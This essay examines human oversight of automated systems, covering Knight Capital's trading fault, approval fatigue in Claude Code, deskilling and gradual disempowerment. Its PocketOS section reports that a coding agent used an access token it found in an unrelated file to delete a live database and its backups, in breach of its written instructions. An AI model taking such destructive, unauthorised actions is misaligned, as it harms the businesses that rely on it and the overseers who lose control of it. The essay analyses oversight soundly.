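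Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, staff updated it for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was designed to stop when a count of the shares already traded showed that an order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the count to another part of the software without retesting the function. The update reused the switch that had once turned the old function on. When orders for the new program arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders to the market.

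In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally acquired about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The fault also affected outsiders, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made more than half of all trades.

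Staff could have found the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the router and named the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings and did not show the account's limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

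Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate at which the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, before anyone could have read the number on the screen. An automatic control could have acted in time. Knight already had one elsewhere, which shut down certain strategies in one trading group when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. Even a basic comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed the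 fault, since 212 went in and millions came out.

### From approving trades to setting limits

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale drew other brokers' attention to the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Traders call this a kill switch or kill function.

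These safeguards change what people do. A trader who handles orders by hand can judge each one before sending it. With an automated router, people decide in advance how large a position may grow, how far a price may move before trading pauses and what should disconnect the system. If it stops, they investigate and decide when to restart it. This moves people from the fast inner loop of control to a slower outer loop, where they have time to think.

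But a limit protects a firm only if people choose it well and connect it to the system it is supposed to restrain. The 2010 crash did not reach the thresholds of the market-wide circuit breakers, and Knight's $2 million limit did not restrain its trading in 2012. A limit that is too strict stops legitimate trading, and staff who keep having to restart a healthy system will be tempted to loosen the limit.

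Limits also need revision as people learn how systems fail. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repetition of the problem. In its reviews, Knight had also mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal that the router lacked a control it needed.

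### How many reviewers AI agents need

Trading programs deal in prices and quantities, which a machine can easily compare with a limit. An AI agent may edit a file, send a message or delete a database, and whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user wanted. This is a reason to have a person approve each action, but the number of people required grows quickly:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

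Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and each action takes 30 seconds to review. Reviewing all 6,000 actions takes 50 hours of work every hour, so the company needs 50 reviewers. With fewer, it can review every action without delay only by spending less time on each.

| Reviewers | Time for each action |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 seconds |
| 25 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 6 seconds |
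| 1 | 0.6 seconds |

Even 50 reviewers are too few in practice, because the calculation assumes that actions arrive evenly and reviewers never take a break. Reviewers who are busy every second cannot catch up after a burst of activity. With 40 reviewers spending 30 seconds on each action, either 1,200 actions an hour would go unreviewed or the agents would have to wait.

Thirty seconds may also be far too short. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them. If 100 such systems each answered one question an hour, reading their messages would again occupy 50 people.

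### Approval fatigue

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests to take an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. The 39% also does not measure how well people detect danger, since a user can reject a harmless plan because another approach seems better. Still, the contrast suggests that people exercise more judgement when they can see the purpose of the work. Permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of another task, and the tendency to approve them by habit because there are so many is called approval fatigue.

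Anthropic tested how well people review individual actions by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers added very little to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

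Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though part of it may arise because testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach 50. Shorter shifts alone would not solve the problem, because even early in a session testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

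The study has important limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making the automated check the default for many of its customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and might have read prompts more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain whether people behave the same way in their own work.

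Anthropic's usage data suggest that many people find approving actions tiresome enough to avoid it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Comparing the automated check with careful approval of every action therefore leaves out what many users actually did.

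Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose which method to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

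In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison agreed that approval fatigue is real and that constant requests to click "OK" do not make people safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

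### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

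Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in to correct it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Even they interrupt only about 9% of turns.

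The reasons for interruptions support both readings to some extent. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, which is real supervision. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate is not enough to tell whether they stop the agent at the right moments or how many mistakes they let pass.

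Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On Anthropic's wider platform, where customers build their own agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks may need more supervision, but they are less practical to supervise because they involve many steps.

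Agents can reduce the need for watching by stopping to ask questions, which lets users correct a misunderstanding before it does harm. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. However, asking depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

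In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher found a quick way to monitor an agent's complicated work. The agent had to classify when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should rise and fall at opposite times. If they don't, something went wrong before the classification began.

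The researcher could also see the rule that separated the two states. A leg moving below a certain speed counted as on the ground, and one moving faster counted as swinging. A more elaborate method might also have been valid, but this one let the researcher compare the decision directly with the movement on the graph. Passi and Singh recommend that monitoring show a few such signs, chosen so that a person can recognise a serious failure in time to act, instead of everything an agent does.

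A quick visual check can still miss a serious error. One of the laboratory's programming languages numbers items from zero, and another numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible, but the labels describe the wrong moments. A person who knows about this problem can add an automatic test for it, so this kind of monitoring depends on experts who have worked out beforehand what might go wrong.

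### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's entire live database. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

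The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. When it had a problem with its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it gave full access to the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Railway's system deleted the volume after a single request, without requiring confirmation.

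The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, so the two were tightly coupled and one mistake destroyed both. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, and cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, in what Crane called a written confession. The agent's answer does not establish what caused the deletion. The missing confirmation step and the location of the backups are easier to verify because they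 are features of Railway's system.

The deletion took nine seconds, less than a third of the time allowed for each review in the earlier calculation. Even someone watching closely would have had little chance to understand the request and stop it. A confirmation step would have delayed the deletion, but an agent with the right access might complete that step itself. Crane therefore wants confirmation to go through a separate channel, such as a text message or email to a person. That would help most if these messages were rare, since people who get many may start to approve them by habit too.

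A token with permission only to manage domains could not have deleted the volume, whether or not anyone was paying attention. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the damage much easier to repair. The agent had written instructions against destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. That emphasis is practical because an agent will sometimes make a bad decision, and a company can limit the consequences.

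### What an automated reviewer leaves for people to control

Even if software reviews an agent's actions, people can still decide how much freedom the agent has. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with its abilities. For example, a company can give an agent access only to a copy of its database, even if the agent is capable of managing the live one. People make that decision over minutes or days, so they have time to think it through.

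People can also keep the most important decisions for themselves. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 48 of the 6,000 actions that the company's 100 agents take each hour would be irreversible. Four people could spend five minutes reviewing each of those 48, whereas it would take 50 people to spend 30 seconds on each of the 6,000.

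This works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. The 0.8% estimate came from an AI model that looked at individual actions without their full context. PocketOS thought its token could change only domains, so it would not have flagged requests that used the token. A company has to decide what to review based on what an action could affect, which may be much more than the agent or its users intend. Reviewing only irreversible actions would also miss harm from many small actions that are each easy to reverse.

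People also have to exercise control before the agent starts, by writing its instructions, and this takes work. The biology team debated how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make assumptions that might be wrong, but detailed ones required scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, and one researcher feared that they would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test of the agent. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but the detailed version cost more to run. Anyone who writes rules for an automated reviewer faces the same choice, because vague rules leave more to the software's judgement and precise ones can cover only the situations their writers have thought of.

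A bad rule in an automated reviewer can affect every agent at once and may lead the reviewer to approve the same bad action thousands of times, whereas a tired employee who approves one bad action has made one mistake. So people need to be able to change the rules, disconnect the agents and find out how well the reviewer works. If they accept its default settings and never check it again, they have passively lost control, even if the reviewer makes fewer errors than they would.

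Reading a random sample of approved actions is a poor way to test a good reviewer. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer stops 90% of those. The 100 agents then attempt six harmful actions an hour, and 0.6 get through on average. Even a person with perfect judgement who checks 120 approved actions an hour would find a harmful one only about every 83 hours, and about 50 would have gone through in that time.

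The method Anthropic's vendor used on its human testers is more efficient. People can plant test actions that look dangerous but have no effect, and count how many the reviewer stops. With 100 tests, a reviewer that stops 90% would usually score between 84% and 96%. People could repeat the tests after each update, but the result would apply only to the kinds of danger they had thought to include, so they would also need to add tests as they learned of new ways agents can fail.

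## Loss of skill and dependence on automation

When software takes over a job, the people who used to do it often stay on as its fallback. If the software fails, they have to notice and do the work themselves. But people keep a skill by using it, so the more reliable the software is, the less practice they get. An organisation can also lose its fallback as the staff who once did the work by hand leave, and some researchers fear that whole societies could lose theirs too.

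### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Some designers consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them, and Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection.

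Operators usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such operators also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than normal.

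Operators also forget how the plant works. Bainbridge compared this to forgetting a school subject after passing the exam and never thinking about it again. Lessons are a poor substitute for experience, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. In 1983 some people already worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

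Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act before understanding the state of the process.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot monitor an automated system well for long. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some employers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

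Companies install a computer to make decisions because it decides faster than people and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess them.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down and has to be kept stable. Well-practised people may be able to respond to a failure that develops over minutes, but only automation can respond to one that develops within seconds. If the consequences of such a fast failure are unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists, nobody should build the process. The last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators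 so rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge drew these arguments from earlier research and did not run an experiment. They are reasons why a fallback might fail, but they do not show how quickly skills fade or how often the loss causes harm.

### Out of the loop

People who take over from an automated system they have been monitoring are often slower or worse at the work than people who have been doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. One possible cause is loss of skill, which may take months or years. Another is loss of situation awareness, which can happen within minutes. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a process, what that means and what is likely to happen next.

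In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on human expertise. They varied how much control people kept. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

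Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People have to work out how the facts fit together when they choose a route themselves, but they can watch a program choose and see the same facts without working that out. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, since people wouldn't forget how to navigate during an experiment.

This suggests that people should keep part of the work so that they stay aware of what is happening, but the evidence for that remedy is limited. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that only a few studies had systematically tested how different degrees of automation affect people, and that their results were mixed.

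### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with weaker protection against pilot error.

One of the co-pilots took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it up. All 228 people on board died.

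| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

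The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. This could easily have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

The pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but those hours included only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. On long flights, autopilots do most of the flying between take-off and landing. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The stall exercises in the two co-pilots' training records dated from 1998 and 2004, when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320.

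The accident closely fits Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover. Within about a minute, the co-pilots had to fly an aircraft in an abnormal state, work out what was wrong with it and judge whether their own actions were helping. But the accident is weaker evidence that automation had weakened their skills. They may never have learned to handle this situation well, and the misleading warning could have confused even pilots with more practice. The co-pilot who was not flying noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, so at least part of the problem was how the two worked together.

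### Colonoscopy with and without AI

To find out whether using automation makes people perform worse, researchers need to measure the same people before and after they use it, which a single accident does not allow. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made this comparison with 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some procedures without it.

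The study compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for almost 28 years on average.

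The fall in detection may have other explanations. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though more of the patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas than women. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

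Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Zhou considers differences between the two patient groups a major concern.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, which was also below the original 28.4%. If AI helped and the later patients were similar to the earlier ones, the rate should have risen. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that AI seemed helpful in earlier trials partly because doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

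Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. They counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
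|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after they no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That would make sense if the doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who expect help become less motivated and focused. Three months is also a short time for a doctor to lose a skill built over decades.

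The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI had not noticeably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. In a three-year study at a single centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), half the examination units had AI, and detection without it did not decline. But in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same team warned that studies of this question differ too much to support a definite conclusion. Together, the findings make a lasting loss of skill from a few months of AI use look doubtful, but people who are used to AI's help may still perform worse when they have to work without it.

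### Whether overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer

Doctors who use AI to find polyps still perform the examination, but people who oversee AI agents may do none of the underlying work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the abilities it requires. A programmer who reviews an agent's code needs to be alert, understand what the agent is doing and know how to write such code. Reading and approving the agent's work all day gives little practice in any of these.

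Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers train AI models partly on people's approval. Tired reviewers may approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce agents whose work is even harder to scrutinise. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it.

Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. The most direct evidence they cite is that experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan said or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became distant from the code they had to review, and some users have described the work as stultifying. This is good evidence that people oversee agents poorly, but the studies did not measure whether the same people had been better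 at it before.

The rest of their case is indirect and comes from research on older automation and on people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions. The evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's experiment is more relevant, but it concerns attention within a single session, which may recover after a night's sleep. To show that oversight itself erodes skill, researchers would have to test reviewers without AI, let some of them supervise agents for several months while others did the work by hand, and then retest both groups.

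Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes many actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The contrast with search engines is a convincing reason why oversight is hard, but it does not establish that people get worse at overseeing agents.

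### When an organisation cannot switch a system off

Someone who has lost a skill can ask a colleague who still has it, unless everyone in the organisation has relied on the same system. In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI accounting software for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that when the accountants lost access to the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

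Staff turnover makes the loss harder to reverse. Suppose a company automates a task, then loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces them with people who have never done the task by hand. After ten years, only about 35% of the staff have ever done it by hand (0.9¹⁰), and after twenty years about 12%. The remaining original staff are also out of practice.

Newcomers may learn less if they start with AI. Researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which people supervising coding agents have to do. The study covered one task and one quiz, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

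An organisation can measure its manual fallback roughly as:

share of the work people could take over = staff × cases each can handle ÷ cases arriving

A hypothetical insurer has 200 employees who each settle 10 claims a day, 2,000 in total. It automates the work and keeps 20 of them. If it switched the software off the next day, they could settle 200 claims, or 10% of the daily total. Some years later, cheap processing has helped the company grow to 4,000 claims a day, and the 20 employees are so out of practice that they could settle only five each by hand. Without the software, they could now settle 100 claims a day, or 2.5% of the total.

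The manager then discovers that the software wrongly rejects 3% of claims. Leaving it on harms 120 customers a day, but switching it off leaves 3,900 claims unsettled. A sensible manager might well keep it running while someone looks for the fault. The manager has a working off switch and the authority to use it, but the company can no longer bear the consequences of switching the software off. The company has lost much of its control, even though nobody was careless and the software did nothing to prevent a shutdown.

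When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the car rental companies that relied on it were in a better position, because they still had other traces of their bookings and people who could make sense of them.

### From dependence to existential risk

If one insurer fails, others can take on its customers, unless they all use the same software and have all lost the capacity to do the work manually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through the accumulation of many smaller disruptions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how such disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

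Lost skills could make a society less able to recover from shocks. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies can no longer work without AI, and a cyberattack disables a widely used model. When they could still work without AI, such an attack would have been a serious inconvenience, and each sector would have helped the others to recover. Now the power company needs the banks, the banks need electricity, and none of them has enough people who can run things by hand. The lack of a fallback matters more than the attack itself. Most collapses of this kind would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe, which would also require that people never recovered.

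Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary incentives, even if AI improved only in small steps and never became hostile.

The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, refuse or leave. If AI does more and more of this work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep using people fall behind. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others, for example if companies run mainly by AI use their wealth to shape laws.

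Chin and colleagues note that this work distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they might still live comfortably. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive. Either form would be an existential catastrophe if it were drastic and permanent.

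People could watch for the route Kasirzadeh describes by looking for growing fragility, such as outages that last longer each time. The route Kulveit and colleagues describe could be harder to notice, because everything might work better every year. They therefore recommend measuring human influence directly, limiting AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's influence, with international coordination so that countries taking these steps don't lose out.

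Lost skill alone is not enough for either route. People who can't do accounts by hand can still vote, own companies and change the law. The argument that people will be disempowered depends on them failing to use those powers while they still have them, because each further step in automation seems worthwhile or because competitors would gain if they refused. That is plausible for a single company but less certain for governments, which have often restricted profitable activities.

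*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is harder to defend for the accumulative route, because a society whose electricity supply and finances repeatedly failed would struggle to keep building chips and data centres, so the process might slow itself down. It is less of a problem for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy could keep growing.

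### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much regret. Satellite navigation has made them worse at finding their way, yet few would go back to paper maps. If AI does a task better than people do, keeping the skill may not be worth the effort. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies, in which AI significantly increased detection whatever the doctor's skill.

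Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often the help is available. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 34%, but the rate without AI drops to 22%. If AI is available for a share *a* of procedures, the average rate is:

34*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

The average exceeds the original 28% as long as AI is available more than half the time. At 99% availability, it is almost 34%, so patients are clearly better off even though their doctor has become worse at working alone.

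The calculation leaves out the skill needed to check the AI. A driver will usually notice a navigation error on reaching a dead end, but a programmer who can't find errors in code may not notice that an agent's program is wrong until it has done damage. Giving up a skill is safer when mistakes are obvious, easy to fix and unlikely to affect everyone at once.

Employers can also require practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. Such practice should preserve ordinary skills, although the Polish doctors did many procedures without AI and their detection rate still fell. Emergencies are harder to practice for, because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge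 therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

Practising a task without automation takes time, and the benefit may not appear for years. A company that pays for this practice could lose business to one that doesn't, so workers may lose the skill to take over from an automated system even where managers understand the skill's value. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to provide the practice.

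The best reason to doubt that dependence on AI must end in disaster is that societies have mostly managed their dependence on older technology. Few people could live without electricity, but hospitals keep generators, and power companies employ engineers who can restore the supply. A society needs only enough people with the skills to repair the system and keep essential services going in the meantime.

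This argument holds for AI only as long as those specialists exist. Generators and power lines did not replace the engineers who maintain them, but companies already use AI agents to write and repair software. Rinta-Kahila, quoted in Scientific American, calls generative AI the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation in this way, and warns that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding without hands-on experience. A society could keep that knowledge by training some programmers without AI, which would be a far smaller sacrifice than asking everyone to give up AI.

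## Authority to intervene, legal duties and blame

A supervisor who is alert, well trained and still able to do the work by hand can lack control of an automated system because someone else decides whether it stops. Some supervisors have no power to intervene, and others have formal authority but face consequences for using it.

### Overseers who cannot object

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers supervised the software and could change its classifications, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in its report *Human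 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades. The algorithm set about 40% of A-level grades below teachers' predictions. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Ministers had that power and dropped the results within days, after public protests.

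Overseers with real authority may still have personal reasons not to use it. Someone who wrongly overrides software has made a visible mistake, while someone who follows its bad advice can blame the software. In the invoice example, where a missed error did ten times as much harm as a needless objection, a reviewer should object once the chance of an error exceeds about 9%. But if a needless objection harms the reviewer personally four times as much as a missed error, the reviewer benefits from objecting only when that chance exceeds 80% (odds of 4 to 1). When the chance is between 9% and 80%, a reviewer may recognize that an objection is warranted and still not make it.

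Targets can have the same effect. An employee who must process 60 files in an eight-hour day might need 6 minutes to approve the software's decision but 30 to reject it, because rejections require a written justification. Approving everything would leave two hours free, and each rejection would add 24 minutes, so the employee could reject at most five files a day. If the software were wrong about nine, four errors would go through even if the employee noticed them all.

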